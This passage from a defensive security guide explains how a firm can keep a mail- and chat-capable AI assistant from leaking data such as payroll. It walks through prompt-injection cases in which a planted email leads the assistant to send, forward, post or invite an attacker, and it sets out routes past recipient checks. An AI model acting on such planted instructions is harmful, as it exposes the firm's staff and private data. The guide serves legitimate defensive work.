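Guest accounts cause a similar problem. A firm creates one so that an outsider can sign in and use shared files or join groups. If the assistant's software treats everyone in the firm's directory as internal, it will also accept guests. In Microsoft 365, a guest's username can end in a domain that belongs to the host organisation, although the guest's mail goes elsewhere. The software should check the account type and the delivery address, and ignore the username.

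A directory entry can also give an outsider an internal-looking address. For example, Northfield could set up bookkeeping@northfield.example for its freelance bookkeeper and have it deliver to her Gmail account. A message to that address would pass the domain check, and a person approving it would have little reason to object.

Warnings in the mail program may not help the person either. Gmail doesn't warn about an outside recipient who is in the organisation's directory or the user's contacts, according to GoDMARC's *Google flag external email*, a vendor's copy of Google's instructions.

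### Finding the final readers

To find out who can read mail at an address, an administrator can follow it until only people are left. Software can do most of this automatically:

1. Find out what the address is. It may be a person's mailbox, a shared mailbox, a group, or an entry that points to another address.
2. If it points to another address, follow it there.
3. If it is a group, list its members and anyone else who can read its stored messages.
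4. If it is a mailbox, list the owner, the delegates (people with permission to open someone else's mailbox) and any connected apps that can read the mail. Add any address to which the mailbox forwards messages.
5. If a ticketing system reads the mailbox, list the support staff, the requester, and everyone who can see the ticket or receives notifications.
6. Repeat the process for every new address, group or mailbox. Skip those already checked, because two groups can contain each other.
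7. If a lookup fails, or the software can't see who is behind an address, assume that an outsider can read it.

Google's *Address the external members warning* explains that Google Groups shows a warning when a group, or any group inside it, has an outside member. But the list of outside members covers only the selected group, so it is important to repeat the check for each group inside it. An administrator who looks only at the main group might find no outsiders and wrongly conclude that the warning was a mistake.

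An internal-only rule checks only the domain of the recipient's address. A better rule requires everyone who ends up reading mail sent to that address to be on the organisation's staff. To keep the data in a message secret, the organisation needs every one of those readers to be entitled to it. If a message has several recipients, each address has to pass the check.

Suppose the only people entitled to Northfield's payroll are the finance manager, the head of personnel and the managing director. The method gives these results for the three internal destinations:

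| Address | Final readers that the method finds | All staff? | All entitled to the payroll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's account | Priya, and a colleague who opens her mailbox when she is on leave | Yes | No |
| Support mailbox | The support desk, the requester, and anyone copied on the ticket | Not if the ticket includes a customer | No |
| Project group | Priya, two engineers, and a contractor who belongs to a smaller group inside it | No | No |

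The attacker in Priya's account doesn't appear in the results, because the mail system treats the attacker as Priya. A rule that all final readers must be staff would therefore allow the message. A rule that they must be entitled to the information would block it, because Priya shouldn't have the payroll. But if the attacker had taken over the head of personnel's account, the message would pass both checks. The method can find access the firm has granted, but the firm needs other security measures to detect stolen accounts.

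The contractor is easier to find, because the first lookup returns Priya, the engineers and the smaller group, and the second returns him. Google should filter him out of mail to the main address if it classes the project group as internal, but he gets the message if it classes the group as external.

Deciding who is entitled to read a document is often harder than finding out who can read the message, since few firms keep a list of entitled readers for every document. File permissions are a reasonable substitute. If everyone who will be able to read the message can already open the payroll file, sending it reveals nothing new to them. This is the same test used for replies that may disclose new data, but it covers everyone who can read the message, not only the people in its address fields.

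The method can raise false alarms. If Northfield used both Google and Microsoft for mail, Google would class a colleague with only a Microsoft mailbox as external, despite her northfield.example address. A mistyped address in a member list can have the same effect. Google also notes that its programming interfaces may list outsiders in nested groups whom the mail system would filter out. These errors can block a legitimate message but don't cause a leak, and an administrator can correct the ones that come from a bad entry.

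### When the result goes out of date

The people and systems that can read mail sent to an internal address may change whenever someone joins a group, becomes a delegate, connects an app to a mailbox, or links an address to a ticketing system. An administrator who approved a project group in January therefore can't rely on that approval in June.

In February, Google planned to reject attempts by administrators' software to add an outsider to an internal group. Google (2026) dropped this plan in June because it would have caused problems for groups that copy their membership from another system. Google now changes the group's setting automatically so that administrators can add outsiders. A routine update from a personnel database could therefore turn an internal group into an external one without anyone reconsidering whether the group is safe.

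More people may also control membership than the administrator expects. Google says that since January 2026, groups that used to let the whole organisation manage members have let all group members do so instead. Whether those members can add outsiders depends on the group's other settings. If an administrator switches a group from internal back to external, outsiders in the groups inside it regain access, but someone has to add any other outsiders again by hand.

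The software should therefore look up the final readers just before it sends each message. If this takes too long for large groups, it can keep a result for a few minutes and discard it sooner if the directory changes. A result from last week's audit is useful for choosing which addresses to allow, but it is too old to use for deciding whether a particular message can be sent.

A check when a message is sent can't cover people who gain access later. Google Groups lets people with access to a group read its messages on the web, so someone who joins a project group next month may be able to read a payroll summary sent to it today. A support desk can also add a customer to a ticket that already contains private messages. Sending sensitive data only to individual mailboxes avoids most of this risk. A new delegate could still read old mail there, but there are fewer such changes to watch.

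### Listing people instead of a domain

An allowlist of named people is stronger than an internal-only rule because it blocks new addresses until somebody adds them. If Northfield permits its whole domain, it also permits every address that anyone creates there later, including groups, ticket addresses and entries that deliver to outsiders. Permitting only the full addresses of the head of personnel and the managing director would exclude all of these.

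A short list also gives the attacker fewer useful accounts to break into. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of breaking into any given account during a year, and the assistant may write to n accounts. If the break-ins are independent, the probability that the attacker gets into at least one permitted account is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 0.5%, this is about 63% if the assistant may write to all 200 accounts at a firm, and 1.5% if it may write to only three.

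Real break-ins aren't independent, because attackers often use one account to get into others. Attackers may also target the people on the list because they tend to have access to money and private data. In Proofpoint's figures, targeted attacks led to a takeover at 66% of organisations, compared with 29% for untargeted ones. But even if each of the three people were ten times as likely to lose an account, the probability would be about 14%, well below the 63% for the whole firm.

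If the finance manager needs her assistant to write to more people than this, Northfield could keep a short list of allowed recipients for messages that draw on payroll or other sensitive files, and a longer one for routine mail such as meeting arrangements. The software would have to choose the list based on what the model had read, because planted instructions could make the model describe a sensitive message as routine.

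Each entry on the list should be one person's mailbox, and the software should still check it for delegates, connected apps and forwarding. Someone also has to remove people who leave or change jobs. Northfield shouldn't reassign a former employee's address while it is still on the list, because the assistant would let the new owner receive everything the previous owner could.

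## What happens when internal mail is forwarded outside?

A mailbox can forward its mail automatically, so a message the assistant sends to a permitted colleague may reach an outsider moments later. This can happen even if the colleague is entitled to read the message and nobody else currently has access to the account.

Suppose an attacker broke into the account of Northfield's head of personnel last spring and created a forwarding rule that sends a copy of his mail to an outside address. Northfield discovered the break-in and reset his password, but nobody looked for the rule. The attacker now plants an email in the finance manager's mailbox, asking her assistant to send him the payroll summary:

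1. The model proposes a tool call with the head of personnel's address in the recipient field. The wrapper finds that address on the allowlist and passes the message to the mail service.
2. The mail server delivers the message to its only envelope recipient, the head of personnel.
3. His forwarding rule applies to the new message, so the server makes a copy with a new envelope recipient, the attacker.
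4. The server sends the copy out of the organisation.

The wrapper checked the recipients before the mail server added the attacker's address, and no tool call contained that address. A recipient limit at the mail provider wouldn't help either, because it applies only to messages sent with the assistant's credential, and the forwarded copy is sent from the head of personnel's mailbox. The finance manager's sent folder shows only one message, addressed to a colleague.

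The assistant's software could prevent this by checking the mailbox's forwarding settings before it sends, to see who would finally receive the message. Otherwise Northfield depends on its mail server, which handles the outgoing copy and can refuse to send it.

Forwarding can also cause a leak without a break-in. Employees sometimes forward work mail to a personal account for convenience, and that account may have weaker security than the firm's.

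### Which kinds of forwarding the mail server can block

Mail can leave a mailbox automatically in four ways:

- **A user's rule or setting.** The owner of the mailbox, or an attacker using the account, tells the mail service to forward some or all of the incoming mail.
- **An administrator's mailbox setting.** An administrator sets up forwarding for someone else's mailbox, for instance when that person leaves.
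- **A mail flow rule.** The mail server redirects or copies messages that meet some condition, whoever they are addressed to.
- **An automation.** A program reads each new message and sends its contents in another one. The mail server may treat this as ordinary mail that happens to have similar text.

Microsoft and Google both have a control called automatic forwarding, but neither company's control covers all four.

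| Kind of forwarding | Exchange Online's control | Gmail's control |
|---|---|---|
| User's rule or setting | Covers it; blocks outside addresses by default | Covers it; allows any address by default |
| Administrator's mailbox setting | Covers it; blocks outside addresses by default | Probably doesn't cover it |
| Mail flow rule | Probably doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |
| Automation that sends a new message | Doesn't cover Power Automate, Microsoft's own automation tool | Probably doesn't cover it |

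### Exchange Online

In Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, the main control over forwarding is a setting in the outbound spam filter policy. An administrator can set it to On, Off or "Automatic - System-controlled", which is the default. According to Microsoft, the default used to allow outside forwarding but now has the same effect as Off for all customers. When forwarding is off, Exchange blocks the forwarded copy and returns an error to the original sender. In the Northfield example, the finance manager would get the error and might be the first to learn that her colleague's mail is set to forward elsewhere.

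An administrator should still choose Off explicitly, which takes a minute, because the default setting may not always block forwarding. Microsoft's own test found that it did, but a commenter on Microsoft's blog reported that inbox rules could forward mail under the default in an organisation that had separately allowed forwarding to one outside domain. The comment may date from before Microsoft finished changing the default.

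The policy doesn't affect forwarding between internal addresses. If the head of personnel's mailbox forwarded to Northfield's project group instead, Exchange would allow it, and the contractor in the group might receive the payroll.

Two other controls can block automatic forwarding. Microsoft's *All you need to know about automatic email forwarding in Exchange Online* (2021) compares them with the outbound policy:

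- A remote domain setting allows or blocks forwarding to a particular outside domain, or to all of them. It covers users' rules and administrators' mailbox settings, but it drops the copy without telling anyone.
- A mail flow rule can reject messages that have the type Outlook gives to automatically forwarded mail. This misses forwarding set up in Outlook on the web or by an administrator, because those copies have the same type as ordinary messages.

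If any of the three controls blocks a message, Exchange normally blocks it even if the others allow it. A firm can combine the controls to make a narrow exception, using the outbound policy to limit which mailboxes can forward mail and the remote domain settings to limit where it goes. Northfield could let one mailbox forward to its auditor's domain and block all other external forwarding.

Administrators can also hide the forwarding option in Outlook on the web. This is a weak measure by itself because users can still create forwarding rules in the desktop program, and existing forwarding continues.

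CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a baseline for Exchange Online that is mandatory for civilian federal agencies. It requires them to disable automatic forwarding to outside domains, except those they have approved. Agencies that follow only this rule can still have mail forwarded outside through Power Automate, because CISA's instructions use the remote domain setting, which doesn't block it.

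### Gmail

According to Google's *Let users automatically forward their own Gmail emails*, Workspace users can automatically forward their mail unless an administrator turns the option off. The administrator can also restrict forwarding to internal addresses, which Google defines as those at the organisation's primary and secondary domains, including subdomains. This restriction would still allow forwarding to an outside supplier that uses one of those subdomains, so a firm with such a supplier should turn forwarding off completely.

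When a user adds a forwarding address, Gmail sends a verification link there, and someone with access to that mailbox has to click it. This prevents a user from forwarding mail to a stranger by mistake, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the forwarding address and can click the link.

Google says that turning the option off also stops existing rules and filters from forwarding messages, so an administrator doesn't have to find every rule first.

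CISA's *Google Mail* recommends disabling automatic forwarding, especially to outside domains. This is a recommendation ("should"), while the Exchange rule is a requirement ("shall"). *Google Workspace Gmail* (2026), a security checklist entry from NIST, the American standards agency, shows that CISA issued a newer edition in July 2026, so agencies should check the current wording.

Google gives administrators a separate feature called address maps, which adds or changes the recipients of incoming mail. Google says an organisation can use address maps and automatic forwarding separately or together, so turning off users' forwarding probably has no effect on address maps.

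Google says the user setting controls forwarding rules and filters. An outside program with permission to read and send a user's mail uses neither, so it could probably continue to copy messages. For Google's own Workspace Studio flows, an administrator can use that product's approval settings and DLP rules.

### Rules that copy everyone's mail

An attacker with an administrator's account can create a rule that applies to the whole organisation. A Chinese espionage group that Google calls UNC6508 did this to research institutions in North America. The Next Web's *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group’s favourite exfiltration* dates the group's break-ins from September 2023 to November 2025 and lists medical, academic and military research organisations among the victims.

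The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group carried out the theft by gaining access to an administrator's account and creating a content compliance rule, a Workspace feature that scans mail for chosen words and can copy matching messages. The rule looked for nearly 150 keywords, search terms and email addresses. When a message matched, Workspace sent a hidden copy to the group's Gmail address, which Google has since disabled. In *Custom Malware Named INFINITERED*, Google employee dnehoda (2026) writes that the group remained undetected for over a year.

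The group didn't use an AI assistant, but a forwarding rule like this could also copy an assistant's messages. If Northfield had a rule that matched the word "payroll", it could send the summary to an outsider without a planted email, even if the assistant had sent it to the right person at the finance manager's request.

trackr.live's *Gmail Content Compliance* (2026) notes that a firm that looks only at users' forwarding settings won't find such a rule. It also warns that Google is replacing the log events that record changes to these rules, and that the old events are due to disappear after August 2026. An alert that still relies on the old events may now fail to trigger, so administrators should test it by making a harmless change to a rule.

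Exchange has a similar gap. Microsoft's description of the outbound policy mentions inbox rules and mailbox forwarding but not mail flow rules that redirect messages. A widely used security checklist from the Center for Internet Security tells administrators to delete every mail flow rule that redirects mail to an outside domain, then turn off automatic forwarding in the outbound policy. Tenable reproduces this guidance in *6.2.1 (L1) Ensure all forms of mail forwarding are blocked and/or disabled*.

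An attacker with full administrator rights could also change the assistant's allowlist or turn forwarding back on. Recipient restrictions matter less against this attacker than protecting administrators' accounts and sending alerts to a place the attacker can't alter.

### How Microsoft marks mail from its automation tools

Power Automate is Microsoft's tool for connecting apps and automating tasks, and Power Apps is its tool for building simple business apps. Both can send mail through an Outlook connector. If someone builds a flow that reads each new email and sends the text to an outside address, the outbound policy doesn't block those messages. To address this, Microsoft marks them so that a mail flow rule can detect them.

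Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* explains the method. The connector adds two headers, lines of technical information that mail programs don't normally show:

- *x-ms-mail-application* names the tool, such as "Microsoft Power Automate". It also contains the workflow identifier, a code for the particular flow that sent the message.
- *x-ms-mail-operation-type* gives the action, which is Send, Reply or Forward.

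An administrator then writes a mail flow rule that rejects a message if its recipient is outside the organisation and its headers contain specified text. Microsoft's example checks for "Microsoft Power Automate" in the application header and Send or Forward in the operation header.

The example rule doesn't include Reply, so if an attacker emails a mailbox that a flow answers automatically, the reply would still get through and may contain private data. An administrator can add Reply to the rule or leave out the operation header.

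Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* (2021) takes the broader approach, with a rule that rejects any message to an outside recipient if the application header contains "Power Automate", whatever the operation. Before writing the rule, the site tested a flow that sent an email to an Outlook.com address whenever someone added an item to a SharePoint list, and the message arrived with both headers.

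One reader who tried this found that the rejection notices created a mail loop. Each notice probably arrived in the mailbox as a new message and triggered the flow again. The reader fixed this by quarantining blocked messages instead of rejecting them.

A rule that matches only "Power Automate" misses messages from the other tools. According to Microsoft's *Office 365 Outlook*, the connector writes "Microsoft Power Apps" for Power Apps and "Azure Logic Apps" for Logic Apps, an automation service for developers that is similar to Power Automate. A firm that uses all three should include all three names in the rule.

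#### Exempting a flow

Some flows legitimately send email to outsiders, such as one that sends customers their receipts. The administrator can exempt a flow by adding its workflow identifier as an exception to the rule. Exchange also allows exceptions for a sender's address, but that is usually too broad because it exempts every flow that sends from the address.

Even an exception for a single flow remains in place after someone edits the flow. If a colleague later adds a step in which a model chooses the recipient, the flow probably keeps the same identifier, so the exception still applies. It would be safer to limit the exception to particular recipients as well, and to let only a few people edit the flow.

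#### Where the headers are missing

The method doesn't work in GCC High and DoD, two of Microsoft's separate clouds for US government work, because Microsoft doesn't use these headers there. An administrator could create the rule without an error, but it would never match a message. Organisations in these clouds can instead restrict a dedicated mailbox for automations, or block the Outlook connector for flows that don't need it.

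The headers may also be missing when a flow doesn't use the Outlook connector, which adds them. For tasks that the connector can't do, Microsoft's guide suggests using another connector to send requests directly to Microsoft Graph. A message sent this way probably won't have the headers. An administrator who relies on the header rule should use a data policy to block the other connector wherever people don't need it.

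It's unclear whether messages from Copilot Studio agents have the headers, and if so, with what values. Microsoft's *Outlook.com*, a guide to the connector for personal mailboxes, lists Copilot Studio among the products that can use the connector and states that the connector adds the headers to every email. But both this guide and the one for work mailboxes give values only for Power Automate, Power Apps and Logic Apps.

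A firm can find out by having its agent send a harmless message to an outside mailbox the firm controls, then reading the headers. It should test each way its agents send mail, because an agent that calls a Power Automate flow may produce different headers from one that uses the connector directly. If the headers are missing, a dedicated mailbox is again the alternative.

### When the assistant can create a forwarding rule

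Some assistants can create mailbox rules or filters as well as send email. An attacker could plant an email with instructions for such an assistant to forward all the finance manager's future mail to the attacker.

A recipient check on sending doesn't apply to this request, because the assistant only changes a forwarding setting and the mail server sends the copies later. The attack also does more lasting damage than a single leaked email. The attacker needs to mislead the model only once, and the forwarding continues even after someone deletes the planted email or disconnects the assistant.

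Server controls would stop some of these rules. Exchange's default would block copies to an outside address. Gmail's default would allow them once the attacker clicked the verification link and the assistant switched forwarding on. Neither default would stop a rule that forwards the finance manager's mail to Priya's compromised account, because that address is internal.

The assistant therefore needs a separate restriction on changing mailbox settings. For most assistants, it is best to provide neither a tool for creating rules nor any permission that allows it. Microsoft's Outlook.com connector, for example, has an action that forwards one email but none that creates a rule. The recipient check should also cover forwarding a single email, because the model may have chosen the address.

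Removing the tool isn't enough if the assistant can set up forwarding another way. An assistant that controls a web browser can open the mailbox's settings page, and one that builds automations can create a flow that copies every new message. Turning off users' forwarding at the server would prevent forwarding through the settings page, and the firm can require a person to review each new flow before it starts.

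If people want their assistant to sort mail, the software can accept rules that only move or label messages and refuse any that forward or redirect them. It should also refuse rules that delete messages, since an attacker could plant an instruction to create one that hides bounce messages and security warnings. A firm that needs the assistant to set up forwarding should check the destination against the allowlist and ask the user to approve each rule, showing them the full address.

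### Auditing existing forwarding

New restrictions don't remove existing forwarding, so a firm should check for it before letting an assistant send mail. The check needs both a list of forwarding settings and a test message, because the list can miss an automation and the test can miss a rule that is temporarily inactive.

#### List the settings

In Exchange Online, the administrator can start with the "Auto forwarded messages" report, which shows which users' mail is automatically forwarded to outside recipients. The report covers only cloud accounts, so if some mailboxes are still on the firm's own servers, Microsoft recommends a mail flow rule that detects a header that inbox rules add.

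The administrator should then check the forwarding settings of each mailbox on the allowlist and read the organisation's mail flow rules. Tenable's *CIS Microsoft 365 v3.0.0 E3 Level 1.audit* includes a command that lists the rules that redirect messages. The command doesn't cover rules that add a Cc or Bcc recipient, so the administrator needs to check for those separately.

In Gmail, the administrator should review users' forwarding, address maps, routing settings and content compliance rules. Logs can help date a change. According to CraftedSignal (2024), Workspace records an event called *email_forwarding_out_of_domain* when a user sets up forwarding to an outside address. Elastic's *Google Workspace Gmail Routing or Forwarding Rule Created or Modified* describes an alert that runs every ten minutes and detects changes to administrators' routing and forwarding settings. Both detect changes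 as they happen, so they won't reveal forwarding set up before the logs begin.

Finally, the administrator should list the automations and connected apps that can read each permitted mailbox. For flows that have already sent mail, another header from Microsoft's connector, *x-ms-mail-workflow*, gives the flow's name and identifies the run.

#### Send a test message

The administrator then sends a harmless message to every permitted address and looks for copies:

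1. Write a message with no private data and put a different random code in it for each address. The code shows which mailbox a copy came from.
2. Include some ordinary words that an attacker might look for, such as "payroll" or "contract". The rule in the UNC6508 case copied only messages that matched its list, so it might have ignored a message that just said "test".
3. Send the message from the assistant's usual mailbox and with its usual tool, because some rules apply only to certain senders.
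4. Wait at least a day. Microsoft says that its mail triggers can occasionally take up to an hour to start a flow, and other automations may run only once a night.
5. Search the server's outgoing mail for the codes, and look for bounce messages. Also check the outgoing mail from each tested mailbox, since an automation may have summarised the message and left out the code.

The result often indicates what kind of forwarding is responsible:

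| What the administrator finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A copy from the tested mailbox to an outside address | A user's rule or an administrator's mailbox setting |
| A bounce message stating that the organisation doesn't allow external forwarding | Forwarding that Exchange blocked, but that someone should still remove |
| An extra outside recipient on the original message | A mail flow rule or content compliance rule |
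| A new message with Microsoft's automation headers | A flow or app that uses the Outlook connector |

If a copy goes outside, Northfield should take the address off the assistant's allowlist until someone finds and removes the cause. It should also ask the mailbox's owner about the forwarding. If the owner doesn't recognise it, the account may be compromised, and the firm should find out what else has been sent to that outside address.

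A clean result is weaker evidence because the test can miss some forwarding. An Outlook rule attached to an out-of-office reply, for example, forwards mail only while the reply is on, so a test at any other time will miss it. A program that reads the mailbox and uploads messages to a website won't appear in the mail logs, which is why the list of connected apps matters. Northfield should repeat the test every few months, and whenever it adds an address to the allowlist or recovers a compromised account.

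## Do the same restrictions work for chat messages and calendar invitations?

Email restrictions are not enough by themselves for chat messages and calendar invitations. An email lists its recipients, but a chat message goes to a channel, and the text of a calendar invitation goes to everyone on the event. A rule that blocks outside email addresses could therefore still let the assistant post a payroll summary in a channel that outsiders can read. Software also has to look up who belongs to the channel or event, and even then someone may join later and read what the assistant wrote.

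*Slack Post Message MCP API*, the documentation of a community project, describes a tool call for posting in Slack that contains only a channel and the text. The channel is an identifier such as C12345678 or a name such as #general, so a domain rule has no domain to match.

If a developer reuses an email check for chat, it can wrongly block messages or wrongly allow them. The sample code in Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients* would refuse every message if the developer supplied the channel identifier as an address, because the identifier isn't a permitted domain. If the developer passed on the chat message unchanged, the code would find no recipients and allow every message.

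### Finding out who can read a channel

A firm can start with an allowlist of channels. The list should use identifiers, because Slack warns that a channel shared by two companies can have a different name at each. This keeps a misled assistant out of any channel that isn't on the list, but the listed channels can gain new readers at any time. Before each message to a Slack channel, the software should therefore:

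1. Fetch the channel's details and read the property *is_ext_shared*, which is true if the firm shares the channel with another organisation. The similar *is_shared* also covers channels that link a company's own workspaces, so it would cause false alarms.
2. List the members. Slack's tool for this returns only user identifiers.
3. Look up each member's account. No single property marks an outsider, so the software has to compare the member's team with the firm's own. It should also check for guests, who have accounts in the firm's own workspace.
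4. Refuse to post if a lookup fails or if any member shouldn't have the information.

The member list is enough to identify the final readers of a private channel within one company. Employees can open a public channel without joining it, so the software should count everyone with a full account as a final reader.

Slack Connect channels, which up to 250 organisations can share, are harder to restrict because each organisation decides whether the channel is public or private on its own side. A channel that is private at Northfield may be public at a supplier. Employees there who aren't on the member list could probably read it, so it is safest to assume that everyone at the supplier can.

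### What Slack lets an app post

Slack invitations for people from other organisations can let them either only post or also invite others. With the second kind, an outsider Northfield trusts could bring in someone Northfield has never heard of, although administrators on Enterprise plans can limit whom outsiders may invite.

Slack's controls on apps don't account for these readers. Slack runs an MCP server that lets an assistant post in any type of conversation. An administrator can approve or reject the app and search the audit logs for its actions, but Slack's description of the server mentions no list of permitted channels. Sending requires the chat:write permission, which Slack classes as low-risk and suggests always allowing. That is reasonable for a bot that announces software updates, but too permissive for an assistant that can also read the finance manager's mailbox.

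Slack tells developers that an app must ask for confirmation before it shares sensitive internal data with an external partner. Developers might not follow this instruction, so a firm that buys an app should test whether the app asks.

A check on ordinary messages also leaves out the same server's tools for uploading files to a channel, sharing documents, starting new conversations and scheduling messages. Scheduled messages are a particular problem because the channel's members may change between the check and the posting time. It would be safer to remove the scheduling tool and have the firm's own software hold the message, then check the members just before posting. Direct messages need a check too, since a Slack bot can write privately to an outsider if both are in a shared channel.

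### OpenAI's advice and Anthropic's setting

OpenAI's workspace agents can answer questions and post scheduled reports in Slack. OpenAI recommends that builders who connect a personal account limit the agent to "a trusted Slack channel containing your company employees only". The advice is just as sensible for an agent with a service account, because the channel's members can read its answers whichever account it uses.

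OpenAI doesn't appear to block agents from posting in Slack channels that include guests or other companies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* explains how to add an agent to public and private channels but describes no such restriction. Administrators can control who may use agents in Slack, but this doesn't limit who reads the answers. If a guest joined an employees-only channel after a builder had chosen it for an agent, the agent would probably keep posting there.

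While an agent is active in Slack, only its owner can add or change its apps. This at least stops another editor from connecting the payroll system to an agent that already posts in a channel with outsiders.

Anthropic enforces a similar limit in Claude Tag, its assistant for Slack channels. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag is off by default in any channel that includes a guest or is shared with another company. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* ruled out shared channels altogether, but an administrator can now allow them.

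The administrator can choose "Channel only", which lets Claude answer without the connections, instructions and memory it would otherwise get from the wider workspace. Claude also can't search the workspace or read other channels. If a guest joins during a conversation, the next message from an employee restarts the conversation with this reduced access. The setting limits what Claude can disclose, so it helps even when the firm wants Claude to talk to outsiders.

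But connections attached directly to the channel still work. If Northfield attached its payroll system to a channel and then shared the channel with a supplier, the supplier's staff could ask Claude what Northfield's employees earn. Anthropic advises administrators to check which connections a channel has before sharing it.

These settings also don't control which employees can see what. *Claude Tag*, a set of personal notes on the product, quotes Anthropic as calling its check for sensitive content "a screen, not a guarantee". According to the notes, the check doesn't test whether other people in the channel have the same access as the person who asked. Claude could therefore answer a question from the finance manager by posting salaries in a channel that Priya can read.

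### Microsoft Teams and Google Chat

Outsiders can join Microsoft Teams channels either as guests or through shared channels. Guests can join standard and private channels but not shared ones, and Microsoft says they can do much the same in a team as employees. People from another company can join a shared channel with their own work accounts after administrators at both companies have linked the two organizations. Software that looks only for guest accounts would miss these people.

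Administrators can list the domains guests may or may not come from, as Microsoft's *Allow or block B2B collaboration with organizations* explains. By default, employees can invite people from any domain. Teams checks the list when someone sends or accepts an invitation, and people who have already accepted keep their access. If Northfield blocked gmail.com today, a freelance bookkeeper who joined as a guest last year could still read her channels.

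Microsoft (2025) announced support for apps in shared channels, with general release due to start in mid-January 2026. Someone has to add the app to each channel, so a firm can keep an assistant's bot out of shared channels by not adding it there. That might not stop an assistant that posts from its user's own account, so the firm should test both kinds of assistant.

The person who creates a Google Chat space (a group conversation) can open it to outsiders. Google also announced ways to talk to people who don't use Workspace, according to a spring 2026 recap reposted by the reseller Suitebriar. A membership check should therefore handle personal accounts as well as other companies' domains.

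thenote.app's *Google Workspace Weekly Recap* reports that administrators can now stop chosen users from creating spaces. This could prevent an assistant from opening a new space with an attacker in it, but not from posting in an existing one. Installation isn't a reliable limit either. thenote.app's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that once a user has installed a Chat app, Google adds it automatically to new conversations. To confine an assistant to particular spaces, a firm would probably have to put the rule in its own wrapper.

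### Channels that accept email

Some chat channels have an email address, so an assistant that can only send email may still be able to post in them. By default, any member of a Slack channel on a paid plan can create such an address. Everyone in the channel can read the mail, including members from other companies.

A Teams channel's email address is at a Microsoft domain such as apac.teams.ms, as Practical 365's *How Secure is Sending Emails to Microsoft Teams Channels?* shows, so an internal-only rule would normally refuse it. An administrator shouldn't add that domain to an allowlist, because other companies' channels have addresses there too, and an attacker could set one up.

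The channel can also have an address that looks internal. In *Default Channel SMTP address domain & Whitelisting Teams domains?* (Chochi, 2020), a thread on Microsoft's forum, Michev explains that Teams can't directly give a channel an address at the company's own domain, but an administrator can create a directory entry with a company address that points to the channel. If Northfield did this, an email to project@northfield.example would pass a domain check and be visible to everyone in the channel.

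Teams and Slack both let customers restrict who may send mail to a channel. A Teams channel can be set to accept mail only from its team's members or from chosen domains. Slack's *Manage incoming emails for your workspace or organisation* describes a similar list of sender domains for Business+ and Enterprise customers. The University of Michigan's help page *Slack* lists four permitted domains, all the university's own.

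Lists of permitted senders don't restrict who reads a message, so a Slack channel that accepts mail from northfield.example would accept the payroll summary from the finance manager's mailbox. The lists are more useful against the first step of the attack. If an assistant reads the channel, anyone with the channel's address could email instructions there, and a list makes this harder.

### When a contractor joins the project channel

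Suppose Northfield has a private Slack channel for a project. Its members are Priya and two engineers, who all have northfield.example accounts. In March, a planted email leads the finance manager's assistant to post the payroll summary there. In June, a contractor from another firm joins the channel.

| Check before posting | Result in March | What the contractor can read in June |
|---|---|---|
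| A domain rule that covers only the email tool | The assistant posts the summary | The salaries |
| An allowlist that includes the channel | The assistant posts the summary | The salaries |
| A rule that every member must be on the staff | The assistant posts the summary | The salaries |
| A rule that every member must already have access to the payroll file | The software refuses | Nothing |

Checks run only when someone sends a message, so none runs when the contractor joins in June and scrolls up to the payroll. The last rule blocks the March message because the channel already included Priya and the engineers, who weren't entitled to see the payroll. If the channel had contained only the three people entitled to it, every rule would have allowed the message, and the contractor could still have read it in June.

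The damage depends on how he joins. If he joins as a guest, he is the channel's only new reader. If Northfield shares the channel with his company, that company can read the history too, and it keeps access to the old messages even if Northfield later stops sharing. Northfield therefore has to delete the payroll summary before sharing the channel. It can't rely on old messages expiring, because each company can have its own retention settings.

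Slack can notify an app when a firm shares a channel with another organisation, but by then the other organisation may already be able to read the history. For some private channels, the app can find out earlier, because Slack changes the channel's identifier as soon as someone starts to share it and can notify the app of the change. This happens even if the other organisation never accepts. The app could then alert an administrator to review the old messages. If the assistant has an allowlist of channel identifiers, the new identifier won't be on it, so the assistant can't post there until someone approves it.

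A simpler precaution is to create a new channel for work with the contractor, because a new channel has no old messages for him to read. As with email, the assistant should send sensitive data only to individual people.

### Calendar invitations

Every attendee of a calendar event normally receives its title, location and description. A planted email could lead the assistant to create a meeting with the attacker as an attendee and the salaries in the description. The calendar service would send the invitation, so a check on the email tool wouldn't apply.

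A request to create an event usually lists the attendees' addresses, which software can check as it would email recipients. Changes to an existing event are harder to check, because the tool call may contain only the event's identifier and the new description. As with a channel, the software then has to look up the existing recipients, including the members of any invited groups.

More people may see the event later, because the organiser can add attendees, and so can the attendees if the organiser allows it. Colleagues who aren't invited may also be able to read the details, depending on the visibility settings of the event and the calendar. Even an event with no attendees could show the salaries to anyone who can open the finance manager's calendar. If the assistant only arranges meetings, the software can leave the description blank or fill it from a fixed template, and mark sensitive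 events as private.

Sana, which sells AI agents to companies, uses one list of permitted domains for both email and calendar invitations. In *Risks with AI agents and how Sana mitigates them*, Åkerman explains that Sana blocks requests to any other domain at the platform level and tells the user why. He recommends starting with the firm's own domain and gradually adding those of trusted partners. With only northfield.example on the list, the assistant couldn't invite an outside attacker.

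With a shared list, an administrator can't restrict email and forget the calendar. But if Northfield adds a supplier for meetings, the assistant can also send that supplier email. The list covers only what people send through Sana's integrations, so an employee can still open the event in an ordinary calendar program and add an outsider.

Google's data loss prevention (DLP) for Calendar scans an event's title, description and location, and can log the event, warn the user or block the change. A block also applies to changes made through Google's Calendar API, so it can stop an assistant. Until a beta release in February, according to Google (2026), the rules covered only files attached to an invitation. Google (2026) made the fuller version generally available in June. The feature is off by default, and the Business Starter, Standard and Plus editions don't include it.

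The announcement doesn't describe any condition based on who attends, so these rules can't replace a recipient restriction. They also depend on recognising the data. Google's examples are credit card and national identification numbers, and a list of names and salaries contains neither. Northfield could write a rule for words such as "payroll", but the model might not use such words.

Google applies the rules of the organiser's department, or those of the calendar's owner if the event is on a secondary calendar. If the assistant pasted the salaries into a meeting that Priya had organised, the rules for sales would apply, so a payroll rule that covered only finance wouldn't. Northfield should therefore turn on the rule for the whole organisation. The rule probably still wouldn't cover a meeting organised by an outsider, so the assistant shouldn't be able to add text to events that its user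 didn't create.

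## How much can a rate limit hold back?

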